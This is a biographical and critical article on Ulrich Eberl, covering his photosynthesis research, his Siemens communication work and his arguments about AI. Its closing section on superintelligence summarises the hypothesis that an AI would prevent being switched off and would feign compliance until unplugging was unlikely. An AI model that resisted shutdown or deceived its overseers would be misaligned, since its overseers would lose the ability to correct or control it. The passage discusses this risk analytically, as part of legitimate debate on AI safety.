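# Ulrich Eberl: science journalist, Siemens innovation communicator and writer on artificial intelligence

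## From photosynthesis research to Siemens and independent writing

Ulrich Eberl, born in Regensburg in 1962, is a German physicist and science journalist. For about twenty years he led innovation communication at the engineering group Siemens, explaining the company's research and new technology to the press, customers and the public. Since then he has worked as an independent author and speaker on the future, artificial intelligence (AI) and robots. His writing on AI explains other people's research to non-specialists, and includes the book *Smarte Maschinen* (Smart Machines) and an essay in *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte*, the journal of Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb). The agency devoted an issue to AI in early 2018. In bpb's *APuZ 6–8/2018 kurz gefasst* (2018), Eberl addressed the introductory question of what AI is and what it can do, while other contributors covered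 care robots, machine ethics and AI in film.

### A doctorate on the start of photosynthesis

Eberl wrote in a 2022 opinion piece for *Physik Journal*, the members' magazine of the German Physical Society, that he studied physics mainly because he wanted to know, in the words of Goethe's *Faust*, what holds the world together at its core. After a general physics degree, he took his doctorate at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) in 1992. TUM's alumni profile of him, *My Robot Is Almost like One of the Family* (2018), lists the doctorate under physical and theoretical chemistry, while the author note to the opinion piece lists it under biophysics. Eberl told the Austrian fund company Erste Asset Management, in *Future 2050*, that it lay at the edges of physics, chemistry and gene technology. These descriptions are compatible because the thesis dealt with the first trillionth of a second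 of photosynthesis, a problem that physicists, chemists and biologists were all working on at the time.

Photosynthesis begins by using light to separate electric charges. In purple bacteria this happens inside a protein called the reaction centre, which holds a row of pigment molecules in fixed positions. When light excites a pair of bacteriochlorophylls at one end of the row, the pair loses an electron. The electron moves to a neighbouring bacteriochlorophyll, then to a related pigment called bacteriopheophytin, and then to a quinone, which is far enough from the original pair that the electron is unlikely to return. In the bacterium *Blastochloris viridis* it reaches these three molecules about 3.5, 5 and 200 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) after the excitation, according to *Absence of electron-transfer-associated changes in the time-dependent X-ray free-electron laser structures*.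 The phrase "the first trillionth of a second" therefore slightly understates the time, since even the first step takes more than three picoseconds.

Ordinary electronics are too slow to follow this, so experimenters use light to time it. One very short laser pulse excites the pigments, and a second, weaker pulse passes through the sample a moment later. Mirrors lengthen the path of the second pulse, and every extra 0.3 millimetres delays it by a picosecond. A pigment absorbs different colours once it has gained or lost an electron, so the colours missing from the second pulse show where the electron is. Experimenters repeat the measurement at many delays to time each step.

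Around 1990, researchers still disagreed about whether the electron stops at the neighbouring bacteriochlorophyll. It might make two hops, or it might go straight to the bacteriopheophytin while the molecule in between helps the transfer without ever holding the electron, a quantum effect called superexchange. The question was hard to settle from timing alone, because a molecule that passes the electron on faster than it receives it will rarely be holding it at the moment of measurement.

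Eberl's scientific papers belong to this dispute. His full name stands among the co-authors of *Primary Charge Separation in Reaction Centers*, by Ogrodnik, Langenbacher and colleagues, and "U. Eberl" was first author of a 1990 paper in the *Zeitschrift für Naturforschung*. (That this is the later journalist is an inference from the name, the field and the years, though a fairly safe one.)

Eberl's 1990 paper described a way to study the direction of the electron's move instead of its timing. Once the electron has left, the positive pair and the negative acceptor form an electric dipole, which one can picture as an arrow. X-ray images of the protein show where each pigment sits, and therefore which way the arrow would point if the electron were on the bacteriochlorophyll and which way it would point if the electron were on the bacteriopheophytin. An external electric field makes charge separation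 easier or harder depending on the arrow's direction relative to the field. When separation slows, more of the excited pigments lose their energy by emitting light, so fluorescence rises. Polarised light selects molecules at particular angles, so an experimenter can use the change in fluorescence to work out the angle between the arrow and the known axes of the pigments. The paper also discussed which of the pigments' light absorptions would best distinguish the two models.

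Low-temperature measurements of this kind on another purple bacterium, *Rhodobacter sphaeroides*, gave a dipole within five degrees of the one expected for bacteriopheophytin. Eberl and his co-authors argued for the single step, but that conclusion has not lasted. *Primary reactions in photosynthetic reaction centers of Rhodobacter sphaeroides* (2014) reported time constants of about 1.2, 3.5 and 220 picoseconds from laser measurements at room temperature. These fit the stepwise account, with a first hop to the bacteriochlorophyll in 3.5 picoseconds. Researchers who used the fluorescence method had themselves noticed that most of the fluorescence came from a slow component, with a lifetime of about 300 picoseconds at 80 kelvin, which might stem from only some 3 per cent of the reaction centres. The single step may have been right only for those few.

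Eberl left the laboratory without pursuing the question further. He returned to the subject in the 2022 opinion piece, in which he wants more physicists to work on artificial photosynthesis, among other fields.

### Daimler, Siemens and SciPress

He went into industry in the year of his doctorate. He worked on the carmaker Daimler's technology publications from 1992 to 1995, then moved to Siemens as head of worldwide innovation communication. These dates come from a German National Library record shown on the *Ulrich Eberl* page of EconBiz, an economics search service. *Zukunft 2050* (Eberl, 2010), a set of lecture slides, also gives his title as "Leiter Innovationskommunikation" (head of innovation communication), next to a Siemens copyright line. Part of his job was running the company's research magazine, *Pictures of the Future*, which he did until 2015.

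The year he joined Siemens is less certain. The library record on EconBiz gives 1996, but a short English note on the same page, taken from DBpedia, a database that draws on Wikipedia, gives 1995. The library record is the better source. The English note misspells Daimler as "Diemler" and omits the name of the magazine Eberl edited, so it seems nobody checked it carefully. However, 1996 doesn't quite fit the "more than 20 years at Siemens" in TUM's profile, because he left in 2015 and would have been there for twenty years at most. A move around the turn of the year would explain most of the discrepancy. According to the author note in Physik Journal, he spent 23 years in industry, which matches the span from 1992 to 2015 whichever date is right.

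According to the English note, Eberl also worked as a journalist for four years before Daimler. It is hard to believe that this was a full-time job, because it would run from about 1988 to 1992, the years of his doctoral research, and the 1990 paper shows that he was active in that research midway through. Neither the library record nor the alumni profile mentions such a post. In 2022 he counted almost 35 years of work on future trends and technologies, beginning at TUM, and the 2018 profile gives almost 30, so both counts also go back to about 1988. The best explanation is probably that he freelanced for newspapers or magazines during his doctorate, though none of these biographies names a publication he wrote for.

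Sources also give two dates for the founding of SciPress, his editorial office for business, science and technology communication. The library record gives April 2015, while TUM gives 2016. Eberl told Erste Asset Management that he set up his own company in 2016, and in the 2022 opinion piece he described himself as an independent author since that year. The better-supported year for the start of his independent career is therefore 2016, although TUM's date is weaker evidence because the university most likely got it from him. "April 2015" is also rather specific for a slip. He may have founded the office while still employed at Siemens and begun to live from it the following year, which would make both dates correct. An entry in a trade register could settle the point.

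His first major subject as an independent writer was AI. For *Smarte Maschinen* he spent several months visiting laboratories in the United States, Japan and Europe. By 2022 he had turned to what he calls the global environmental crises, among them climate change, the loss of species, pandemics, waste and the world's food supply, and had published a book about them, *Unsere Überlebensformel* (Our Survival Formula). In his opinion piece that year, he mentioned AI only as a tool, for instance for optimising energy systems and industrial processes. AI was one phase of a longer career, most of which he spent on technology and social trends in general.

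While writing his own books, Eberl was until 2022 one of the editors of the *Physik Journal*, who rank above the staff who produce the magazine. He and three others signed the notice in which Bartelmann, Denz and colleagues thanked the departing Stefan Jorda and welcomed Maike Pfalz as successor. In a statement for the *Physik Journal* about the role, he wrote that he cared most about where physics can help change the world for the better. He hoped to read more about energy, the environment, mobility, materials and health, which are close to the topics he had covered for Siemens.

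### Lectures with Nao Bluestar

Eberl was giving public lectures well before he left the company. The 2010 slides come from one of them, a talk on long-term trends up to 2050. A few years later, in *Zukunft 2050*, an article for the journal of a Catholic school foundation in Freiburg, he wrote that his book of the same name was chiefly for young people who had yet to choose a career or were choosing one. He wanted the book and the lecture to encourage them to develop their own ideas and take charge of their future. He also argued there that questions about the future belong in almost every school subject, from ethics and geography to the sciences.

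In his later talks, Eberl often appears with a small humanoid robot he calls Nao Bluestar. Nao is a standard model from the Paris company Aldebaran Robotics, and universities use it widely for teaching. One institute at Eberl's old university has 17, according to TUM's *Aldebaran NAO*. The robot is 58 centimetres tall, weighs a little over four kilograms and runs for 60 to 90 minutes at a time. It has two cameras, ultrasonic sensors to detect obstacles, and pressure sensors in its feet.

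In an alumni profile for his old university, Eberl said he had taught his robot, Nao Bluestar, to recite monologues from *Hamlet*, dance, play football, do tai chi and raise a champagne glass for a toast. It has also bought a pretzel, although Eberl had to open the bakery door for it. When it once said it had a sore throat, Eberl gathered that a motor in its neck had overheated and needed to cool down.

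The profile does not explain how he taught the robot these things, and the word "taught" can mislead. On a programmable robot, a monologue requires a stored text and a speech synthesiser, and a tai chi exercise requires a stored series of joint positions. A temperature sensor and a prepared sentence would be enough for the sore throat. None of this requires a machine that learns from examples, the kind Eberl's book is mainly about. The performance probably holds an audience very well, but it may also lead some listeners to overestimate what the robot understands.

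Eberl called the robot's performances "still a gimmick at the moment", and added that people will one day live alongside smart machines as naturally as they use smartphones now. He gives his lectures himself, with only an occasional remark from the robot. He expects university teachers to keep their jobs for a good while, because it takes charisma and social skill to make people want to learn. The pretzel story supports his modest view of today's robots better than his hopes for future ones. In his essay for bpb he counted opening doors among the hardest tasks for robots, and his own robot needed help opening one. A robot's stage routine gives little indication of when such machines will become ordinary companions.

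Most of what the public can read about Eberl's career comes from pages like this alumni profile or from the introductions that hosts write for their speakers. These sources are good enough for posts and titles, and their dates are usually right to within a year. An employer or university could easily contradict a false claim, and the 2010 slides and the signed notice in the physics magazine independently confirm two of his posts. But the sources are close to worthless as evidence of his influence or the quality of his work. TUM calls him "a sought-after speaker" but gives no number of bookings. Erste Asset Management introduces him in superlatives on a page that its legal notice describes as an advertisement. Neither host had any reason to look for critics. The profiles contain no sales figures, independent reviews or citations by other people in the AI debate, which would be better evidence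 of influence.

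## Work for Siemens and books on the world in 2050

As head of innovation communication, Eberl presented the work of Siemens' laboratories to people outside the company in articles, lectures and books. Siemens employed about 45,000 people in research and development in the mid-2000s. Much of his communication work carried the name *Pictures of the Future*, which Siemens used for both a magazine and a method of long-term planning.

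### The magazine

The magazine appeared twice a year from 2001, and readers could order it for free. Eberl is sometimes credited with founding it. According to a bookseller's biography, he was editor-in-chief from 2001, so he probably shaped it from the beginning, but he did not run it alone. The imprint of the autumn 2012 issue, Siemens' *Pictures of the Future* (2012), names two departments as publishers, Corporate Communications and Corporate Technology (the company's central research department), and Eberl signed only for the first. Neither source identifies whose idea the magazine was, so it is safer to call him its editor from the start than its founder.

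That issue runs to about 120 pages on three themes: energy, the internet of things, and technology in daily life. Each theme opens with a short story set decades in the future, followed by trend articles, charts, reports from laboratories and interviews. In the energy story, a visitor to a German museum in 2050 presses his nose against the window to admire a city that has given up nuclear power, and a small robot complains about the spots on the glass. A six-person editorial office and 27 other authors produced the issue. Their interviewees included the head of Germany's energy network regulator and the computer scientist David Gelernter.

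The writing is more candid than a sales brochure. An article on electric cars admits that feeding power from car batteries back into the grid still happened only in laboratories. Another describes how Klaus-Peter Wegge, a visually impaired accessibility specialist at Siemens, inspected a model of a new underground train. His team criticised the lack of grab poles right beside the doors, as the nearest were 60 to 90 centimetres away. But Siemens's own staff had found this fault, and its designers were already working on it. Even the guest editorial was by someone with ties to the company. Achim Steiner headed the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), and Siemens was a UNEP partner that had exhibited in a shared pavilion at that year's Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro.

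The magazine moved to the web in October 2014. Siemens announced the move in *A new digital world* (2014), explaining that people were reading less on paper and promising new articles several times a week. It named the intended readers as customers, business partners, technology journalists and "interested parties". The online version started with 21 dossiers on subjects such as 3D printing and smart grids. Eberl left about six months later.

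### The planning method

Siemens' planners used the method of the same name for corporate foresight, the systematic study of long-term trends to decide what a company should research and sell. *Die Rolle des Corporate Foresight im Innovationsprozess* (Gruber, Kolpatzik and colleagues, 2003), written by two university researchers and two Siemens employees, describes the method. Ten years later, Eberl showed nearly the same diagram as the one in the paper in lecture slides for the German Chemical Society.

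A team begins by projecting today's business forward. For each family of products, it estimates when a new technology will be ready or when customers will need it, and puts the dates on a "roadmap". The method starts from solid knowledge but misses sudden changes, so a maker of film cameras that used only this method would plan better film cameras.

The team therefore also starts with a date five to twenty years ahead, depending on the industry, and describes the world its customers will live in then. The description has to cover society, politics, the economy, the environment, technology, customers and competitors, and Eberl's version adds suppliers. For this, the team draws on megatrends, slow worldwide changes that planners expect to last for decades. Eberl listed population change, the growth of cities, climate change, globalisation, and the spread of information technology into every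 part of life.

The team then reasons backwards from this imagined world, a method Siemens called "retropolation". It asks which products and technologies would have to exist by then, what would have to be ready at each stage on the way, and which tasks must begin now. The team compares the answers with the roadmap to find gaps that a forward projection cannot reveal. The exercise took several months and was sponsored by members of the business divisions' boards. The teams mixed experienced staff with recent graduates, and at the start they invited outsiders, sometimes including competitors. Corporate Technology then checked its research projects against the result.

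One example in Eberl's slides, the village of Wildpoldsried in the Allgäu region of southern Germany, shows how the backward step works. The village generated three times as much electricity as it used, from wind, sun and biomass, but this surplus did not guarantee enough power at every moment because output could swing by 8 megawatts within half an hour. If output fell by that much at a steady rate, the grid would need about 2 megawatt-hours from other sources during that half hour, roughly what 100 electric car batteries of 20 kilowatt-hours each can hold.

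Eberl started from Germany's official target of 80 per cent renewable electricity by 2050, whereas projecting today's business forward would lead a maker of power equipment to better turbines. In the world he started from, a great many villages feed power into local lines that engineers designed to deliver it. Grid operators would first need to know what is happening in those lines, and the village of Wildpoldsried had 200 measuring stations. Solar panels can push up the voltage in a street, so the village also had a local transformer that can adjust it. Batteries and electric cars could absorb some of the surplus power, and software agents, programs that each act for one producer or consumer, could balance the rest. A company can start developing all of this equipment today. Eberl's slide gives no costs or results, so the example explains the reasoning but does not prove that the system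 was worth its price.

One weakness of the method is its megatrends, which Eberl's slides call "worldwide and irreversible". That is nearly true of ageing, but globalisation depends on trade policy, which governments can change, and a team that treats it as fixed will not plan for its reversal. Gruber and colleagues reported that Siemens staff widely accepted the method, but they did not compare any earlier picture of the future with what happened later.

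They also wrote that the method was meant to identify important technologies, find new business, and supply material for the company's communication. Theis (2005), in *Pictures of the Future*, a set of slides from Corporate Technology, likewise listed "business opportunities" among the method's products. The magazine was meant to present the results in readable reports. Eberl's job therefore came after the process had selected the trends from which Siemens might earn money.

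### Company history from the inside

In 2005 Eberl marked a hundred years of central research at Siemens with a long article. He reported that employees had made more than 8,200 inventions in 2004, about 36 per working day, and that the company sought patents for two thirds of them. These figures measure activity, but they are a poor guide to how many of the inventions were good.

The more useful part of the article describes how industrial research changed. Until the 1960s, he wrote, Siemens' researchers had considerable freedom and few budget worries because new physics turned into products fairly easily. From the mid-1970s, market demand increasingly determined research topics. In the 1980s the focus shifted to getting results out of the laboratory faster, and from the mid-1990s project teams had to explain early on how customers would benefit. He also acknowledged how long development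 can take. Siemens researchers had their first ideas for piezo fuel injectors, valves driven by a ceramic that expands under voltage, in the early 1980s, but the injectors did not reach diesel engines until 2000.

The article is weaker where the company's reputation is at stake. Eberl ranked Siemens third by revenue among the world's electrical companies, then moved it to second by counting only the electrical part of General Electric's sales. He mentioned that in 1935 the Nobel laureate Gustav Hertz took over a laboratory Siemens had founded for him, but left out that Nazi racial policy had just driven Hertz from his university chair.

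*Innovative Minds* (2007), which Eberl co-wrote, tells the stories of 30 Siemens innovations. According to a bookseller's description, these involve conflicts and "an ample measure of luck" as well as bold visions and creative freedom, so the book seems to be more than a list of triumphs. Still, a book about innovations leaves out most of the projects that failed. If creative freedom appears in many of the 30 stories, it may have helped, but it may also have been just as common in the failed projects.

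Writing that a company pays for is good evidence of what the company made, when it made it, and what future it wanted customers to expect. Such writing probably contains few factual errors, because engineers and customers would notice them. But it cannot show how the company's products compared with its rivals', what the company abandoned, or whether a problem had a better solution that Siemens did not sell.

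### *Zukunft 2050*

*Zukunft 2050* (in English, *Life in 2050*) is the best-documented book from Eberl's Siemens years. Beltz & Gelberg, a publisher for children and young people, released it in February 2011. It has 240 illustrated pages and reached its fifth edition in 2013. Eberl intended it mainly for young people, but in his slides he also lists managers and politicians among its readers. He says that a German academy for children's literature, working with the environment ministry and the federal environment agency, chose it as climate book of the month.

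The book's central argument is that people can know a good deal about 2050 because much of it already exists or is being built. Children born now will be running the world by then, and today's houses and power stations will still be in use. In an essay on the book, Eberl said China was connecting between 50 and 180 new coal-fired power stations a year, and argued that the world would therefore not run entirely on renewable energy in 2050.

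Some of these examples are stronger than others. Everyone who will be over 65 in 2050 was born before 1985, so a forecaster in 2011 could count them and needed only to estimate deaths and migration. Houses last, but their owners can insulate them or change the heating. A power station runs only as long as it is profitable and the government allows it. Eberl's own slides include a counterexample, Germany's decision to close all its nuclear plants by 2022. A new coal plant therefore makes emissions in 2050 more likely but not certain.

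Eberl expected the world to have about 9.5 billion people in 2050, with 6.5 billion living in cities and 1.5 billion aged over 65, up from 500 million. Germany's population would fall from 82 million to 70 million unless more immigrants came. He also warned that humanity would need three Earths by 2050 if it carried on as before. People were already using resources about 50 per cent faster than nature renews them, the equivalent of one and a half Earths, and he expected consumption to double.

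The technological forecasts are less well grounded. Eberl expected computing power to grow a thousandfold, so that in twenty or thirty years a 50-cent chip could do the work of a 500-euro notebook. That would require a doubling every two to three years. He also expected that most city cars would be electric and drive themselves, buildings would trade electricity, and farms would occupy skyscrapers. He called such things almost tangible reality in the laboratories. But a working prototype is little evidence of whether people will buy the product or what it will cost, and nothing that existed in 2011 guaranteed that farms would move into skyscrapers.

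### Commercial interest and the later environmental books

Eberl's recommendations overlapped heavily with Siemens' products. In the slides he described Germany's energy transition as a puzzle with nine pieces, among them affordable renewables, long-distance power lines, efficient buildings, fast-starting gas power stations, smart grids and new storage. The autumn 2012 magazine reported on Siemens' 75-metre rotor blade, its gas turbine for power stations with more than 60 per cent efficiency, and its device for making hydrogen from surplus electricity. Another piece, "intelligent financing models", also matched a Siemens business.

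The recommendations could still be right. A company that studies long-term needs will try to sell what meets them, so some overlap between its forecasts and its products would exist even if every forecast were impartial. But outsiders cannot tell whether the forecasts led to the products or the reverse. innovations-report's announcement *New Issue (Spring 2012) of "Pictures of the Future" available* (2012) goes straight from a growing world population to efficiency as Siemens' central concern. Using less is also a response to scarce resources, but it gives an equipment maker less to sell.

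Eberl's recommendations after Siemens stopped paying him are a fairer test. His biographies give no reason for his move to independent work, which may have been gradual. The contact line on his slides from February 2013 lists his Siemens telephone number and an e-mail address at SciPress, the name of his later editorial office, so he was using that name two years before he left Siemens.

The clearest difference between the two periods is in Eberl's position on gas. While at Siemens, he already called for an end to the carbon age, but in his slides he also called for gas plants and efficient coal plants with carbon capture. In *The mega cities of the future* (2014), published in the customer magazine trailer world, his account of the energy supply of 2050 begins with "highly efficient gas power plants", next to an illustration from Siemens. In his December 2022 opinion piece for physicists,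 he wanted energy without coal and heating without natural gas. He still listed wind, solar power, electric cars and hydrogen, but had added an end to forest clearance and more sustainable agriculture, which are outside the usual business of an engineering company.

The change fits the suspicion that his employer's business had influenced the earlier list. It doesn't prove it, because many people had changed their minds about gas by 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine had exposed how much Germany depended on it. He kept most of his programme after he stopped drawing a Siemens salary, so commercial interest probably affected the emphasis more than the general direction.

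The opinion piece urged anyone with a talent for applied physics to take it up now, because the next one or two decades would be decisive. It also pointed readers to *Unsere Überlebensformel*, a 416-page book that the Munich publisher Piper had released that year for 24 euros. The book covers nine global crises and looks for solutions in science. One of its smaller examples is the six tonnes of gold that Eberl says lie in old mobile phones in German drawers.

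A reviewer for the Hanns-Seidel-Stiftung, a political foundation close to Bavaria's conservative party, the CSU, praised the book's nuanced account of the measures available. In the introduction to its interview with Eberl, *Work on the solutions is finally underway* (2023), the technical inspection company TÜV NORD adopted his message that the solutions exist and people urgently need to apply them.

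The most informative review of *Unsere Überlebensformel* appeared on the portal that carries the *Physik Journal*. The reviewer was willing to criticise the book despite Eberl's connection with the magazine. The reviewer calls it an interesting and balanced overview, but regrets the lack of diagrams and notes that Eberl gives no source for some of his figures and claims, which makes it hard to judge whether certain proposals are feasible. The reviewer also objects that Eberl recommends growing salad in high-rise buildings and supermarkets without discussing the enormous amount of energy this takes. Indoor farms need electricity for much of the light that outdoor crops get from the sun. Eberl had been describing farms in skyscrapers since *Zukunft 2050*, more than ten years earlier.

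## What Eberl argues about artificial intelligence and its risks

Eberl's longest text on AI is *Smarte Maschinen*, and his 2018 essay for the Federal Agency for Civic Education makes the argument more briefly. He uses "smart machines" to mean robots, vehicles, software and infrastructure that use AI to learn and act. He expects them to spread into every part of life and to do far more good than harm if people handle them properly. He thinks they are unlikely to overtake people in everything, and worries more about weapons and jobs.

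### A book built from laboratory visits

*Smarte Maschinen* (Eberl, 2016) opens at a former racecourse in Pomona, near Los Angeles, in June 2015. Twenty-three teams were competing in the final of a robot competition held by DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department. The 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident had inspired the competition. Radiation there forced workers to turn back before they could open valves and release explosive hydrogen. In Pomona the robots had to drive a car, open a door, turn a valve, drill a hole in a wall and climb over rubble. People in a distant hall helped steer them over a radio link that kept breaking up. The competition's director compared some of the action to watching paint dry, and the winner, Hubo from South Korea, needed 44 minutes.

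Even so, the crowd groaned when a robot fell over and cheered when it got up again. Eberl saw no fear in the spectators' faces. This is better evidence about people than about the machines, since an audience can warm to a robot that does almost nothing on its own.

Each of the thirteen chapters opens with an instalment of a science-fiction story. A man wakes up in 2050 and learns that he has been in a coma for thirty years, since his car slid off an icy road in February 2020. His nurse, Samantha, is an android made by a company called Liscom Robotics. In the second instalment, she mentions that she can transmit data from inside a patient's body at 100 gigabits per second, a thousand times the best rate the man remembers, and the chapter then turns to the history of computing. The story makes the technology easy to picture, but it also shows readers the finished machine before giving any evidence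 that it can be built. Eberl does add that the systems of 2016 fell far short of Samantha's abilities. Liscom Robotics had already appeared in *Tatort Zukunft*, his 2014 crime novel about a murder that only a robot can have committed.

Eberl based the factual parts on laboratory visits and interviews. In Karlsruhe, he spoke to Rüdiger Dillmann, who had worked on learning robots since the 1980s. In Osaka, Hiroshi Ishiguro had built an android double of himself and once sent it to Zurich to give a prepared lecture. In a factory north of Tokyo, 18 robots assembled parts for cash machines alongside human workers and joined in the morning gymnastics.

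Eberl reports that leading researchers on three continents agreed completely about the direction of their field. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of the people he quotes on the point build robots or study AI for a living and had good reasons to expect their work to matter. He might have found less agreement among customers who had tried such machines and given them up.

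In a review of Eberl's book *Smarte Maschinen*, published under the same title, Dauscher praised the extensive research, the 20-odd pages of references and the balanced discussion of forecasts. But he thought that so many quotations made it harder to get a systematic overview, and that the book risked adopting the glossy self-presentation of laboratories and companies. His example was Roboy, a humanoid robot from Zurich that Eberl describes as having muscles and tendons like a person's. Dauscher looked it up and found that ordinary electric motors drove the "muscles" of the current version.

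The review appeared in the *Physik Journal*, which Eberl helped to edit. A short 2020 notice in the same journal, printed among the book reviews by Eberl and Huber (2020), called *Smarte Maschinen* excellently researched. It also recommended his new book *33 Fragen, 33 Antworten*, which answers questions from his lecture audiences in 128 pages. Eberl's role at the journal is a reason to give its praise less weight, but not a reason to discount Dauscher's criticism.

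### Why AI took off, and what it lacked

Eberl gives three causes for the AI boom that strengthen one another. Hardware became much faster. A good smartphone in 2018 could do 100 billion operations per second, as many as a top supercomputer in the mid-1990s, and he expected another thousandfold rise by 2040. The internet supplied huge numbers of pictures, texts and recordings to learn from. Researchers also had better learning algorithms, above all deep learning, which uses examples to train many-layered networks of simple computing units.

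In the bpb essay, Eberl explains why learning beat the older approach, in which programmers tried to give computers rules. A rule that a tree has a trunk and branches also fits an electricity pylon, and a rule about leaves fails in winter. A network trained on a great many photos of trees can recognise trees in new photos without such rules.

He is less reliable on how training works. Eberl writes that a connection in the network grows stronger the more often the network uses it, just as people learn to link a red traffic light with danger. Deep learning usually works differently. A program shows the network a labelled photo, compares the network's answer with the label, and calculates whether making each connection slightly stronger or weaker would have reduced the error. It then adjusts all the connections a little and moves to the next photo. Even a connection in constant use will grow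 weaker if it keeps contributing to mistakes. The network therefore becomes good at whatever the programmers chose to measure, which is not always what they wanted.

Two of the three causes are also enough to explain one of his best examples, AlphaGo Zero. This program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind started with only the rules of the board game Go and learned by playing against itself, without using human games or other data from the internet. Within three days it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

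Eberl called such systems masters of comparing patterns and nothing more. He argued that a network trained on pictures of animals will find animals in clouds or in the noise on a screen. It needs tens of thousands of examples, or even millions, to recognise a cat reliably, while a small child needs a few dozen and will then accept Puss in Boots as a cat too.

By 2020 Eberl had a more drastic example. Japanese researchers had changed one pixel in a picture of a horse, and a network then classified it as a frog with 99.9 per cent certainty. The picture was only 32 by 32 pixels, so one pixel mattered more than it would in an ordinary photo, and the researchers had searched for the most damaging change. The example still supports Eberl's point, because no person would make that mistake.

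Eberl considered the lack of common sense AI's most serious shortcoming. In the essay, he gives the example "The officials forbade the demonstrators to assemble because they advocated violence." A person knows at once who "they" are, but computers of the time struggled to work it out. He also thought a self-driving car would probably brake for a large paper bag blowing across the road, while a human driver would keep going.

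Eberl does not clearly separate limits that better engineering could remove from limits that would remain whatever engineers did. His energy figures describe a limit of the first kind. A brain runs on 20 watts, while a comparable supercomputer needs as much electricity as a town of 20,000 people, but that is a matter of cost. The need for many training examples is a similar limit. A child learns to recognize cats from far fewer examples, but every child has to start from scratch. A computer can process a million examples quickly and, as Eberl himself points out, could pass on what it has learned to other machines of similar design.

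### The case against superintelligence

In the 2018 essay Eberl asks whether machines could one day surpass people in every respect, as the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk feared. His answer takes up only a few paragraphs. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. Much everyday knowledge is not written down. Machines could acquire it only by observing people for a long time, and it is uncertain how well that would work.
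2. Machines have no biological body. They do not eat, sleep, dream, grow up or have children, and they do not know strong feelings.
3. Machines will therefore never have emotional and social intelligence comparable to that of people, even if they can read faces and pretend to have feelings.
4. A superintelligence would have to surpass people in all fields, including these.
5. Superintelligence therefore probably belongs to science fiction and not among the real dangers.

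Eberl's argument depends on the fourth step, which he leaves unstated. The first step is the most cautious, but it has not held up well. People seldom write that demonstrators are more likely than officials to call for violence, yet countless news reports and stories imply it. Language models have learned from text to interpret sentences that depend on such knowledge, without following anyone around for years. The essay also gives a reason to doubt that unwritten knowledge would stay out of reach. Eberl describes iCub, a child-sized robot in Genoa that handles toys, asks its teachers for the toys' names and learns to clear a table. He considers this kind of learning perhaps the most promising way to prepare robots for daily life.

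The move from the second step to the third depends on what "emotional intelligence" means. If it means having feelings, a machine without a body may well lack it, though some philosophers would dispute that. If it means understanding what others feel and responding effectively, a body seems much less important, since a doctor can treat a pain he has never had. Eberl had already written that machines could do part of this, reading basic emotions such as anger and joy from faces better than many people can.

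The larger difficulty is with the conclusion. If machines never match people in empathy, no machine will be superior in all fields. A machine could still be dangerous, though, because it may need only some human abilities to do great harm.

The best-known source of the warning is the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Eberl quotes in the essay. Mannino, Althaus and colleagues (2015) set out its core in a German-language discussion paper, *Künstliche Intelligenz*. They start from the point that an AI pursues whatever goal its makers have given it, intentionally or not. Staying in operation, keeping the goal unchanged, becoming more capable and acquiring resources will help it achieve that goal, whatever it is. A system told to produce as much of something as possible would thus have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, although nobody had given it a wish to survive. If its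 goal attached no value to human welfare, it would harm people whenever that was useful.

This argument does not require the machine to feel anything, and Mannino and colleagues explicitly leave open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. Eberl's third step could even make their warning more worrying, since a powerful machine without compassion would lack one of the things that restrain people. He did not misrepresent his opponents, who also define superintelligence as superiority in every respect, including common sense and social skill, but the danger they describe depends on only part of that definition.

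Eberl's side can reasonably reply that to prevail against people, a machine would have to deceive them, anticipate their countermeasures and cope with situations that nobody had prepared it for. These tasks require common sense and an understanding of people, so a brilliant but specialized machine that lacked both would be fairly easy to stop. In the same issue, the computer scientist Raúl Rojas repeated the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse's advice to pull the plug if computers get too cheeky. Mannino and colleagues argued, however, that a superintelligence would know about the plug and behave as its makers wished until it had reduced the risk of being unplugged. But their argument depends on the machine having the social cunning that Eberl thought machines would lack.

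This reply works well against the AI of 2018, but it cannot justify saying "never". The machine's lack of skill is what would protect people, and only the first step of Eberl's argument concerns the skills a machine would need to threaten them. Eberl was unsure about that step. He called the machine's lack of a body the more fundamental problem, but it adds very little support to his argument.

Elsewhere Eberl is more careful than in the 2018 essay, which makes a claim about what machines can ever be. In *Smarte Maschinen* he wrote only about timing, saying that a machine equal to human intelligence was still a long way off. He likewise told Erste Asset Management that even the smartest computers would remain "blinkered specialists in the foreseeable future", and in 2020 he wrote only that machines superior in all fields were nowhere in sight. Also in 2020, in his short reviews with Marco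 Huber, he wrote that the frightening conclusions of Bostrom's book made it an important warning to everyone who develops AI.

Eberl may have changed his mind, or he may have thought all along that a warning can be useful even if the danger is remote. Essays for general readers are good evidence of what a writer was willing to defend in public, but they leave little room for qualifications. *Smarte Maschinen* has a chapter of about 35 pages on killer robots and superintelligence, so a few paragraphs in a journal are unlikely to contain all his reasoning. The safest reading is that he consistently thought superintelligence was distant, but argued only once in print that it was probably unreachable.

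### Two German positions of 2015

Wolfgang Wahlster, then head of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), held a view similar to Eberl's. He told the IT magazine Computerwoche in 2015 that the idea of AI becoming independent and threatening humanity was science fiction. After more than thirty years in the field, he said, his respect for human intelligence kept growing. He said machines had very little common sense, which also draws on social and emotional intelligence. In everyday matters, they were not yet at the level of a preschool child, and no AI system of the time could teach a child to ride a bicycle.

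Most of this describes the systems of 2015. Wahlster added that researchers wanted to build assistants, not copies of people. Good intentions do not answer Bostrom's warning, though, which is about machines that do something other than what their makers intended. Wahlster's objection to hype was stronger. He recalled that exaggerated hopes had led to bitter disappointment in the United States and then drastic cuts in research funding, and he saw a new bubble forming around machine learning.

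Mannino and colleagues called the label "science fiction" completely mistaken. They cited a survey of the hundred most cited AI experts, most of whom thought human-level AI likely in the first half of this century. They also argued that, whether or not the experts are right, expensive precautions against an unlikely disaster are worthwhile if enough is at stake. With eight billion lives at risk, for example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone corresponds to an expected loss of eight million lives.

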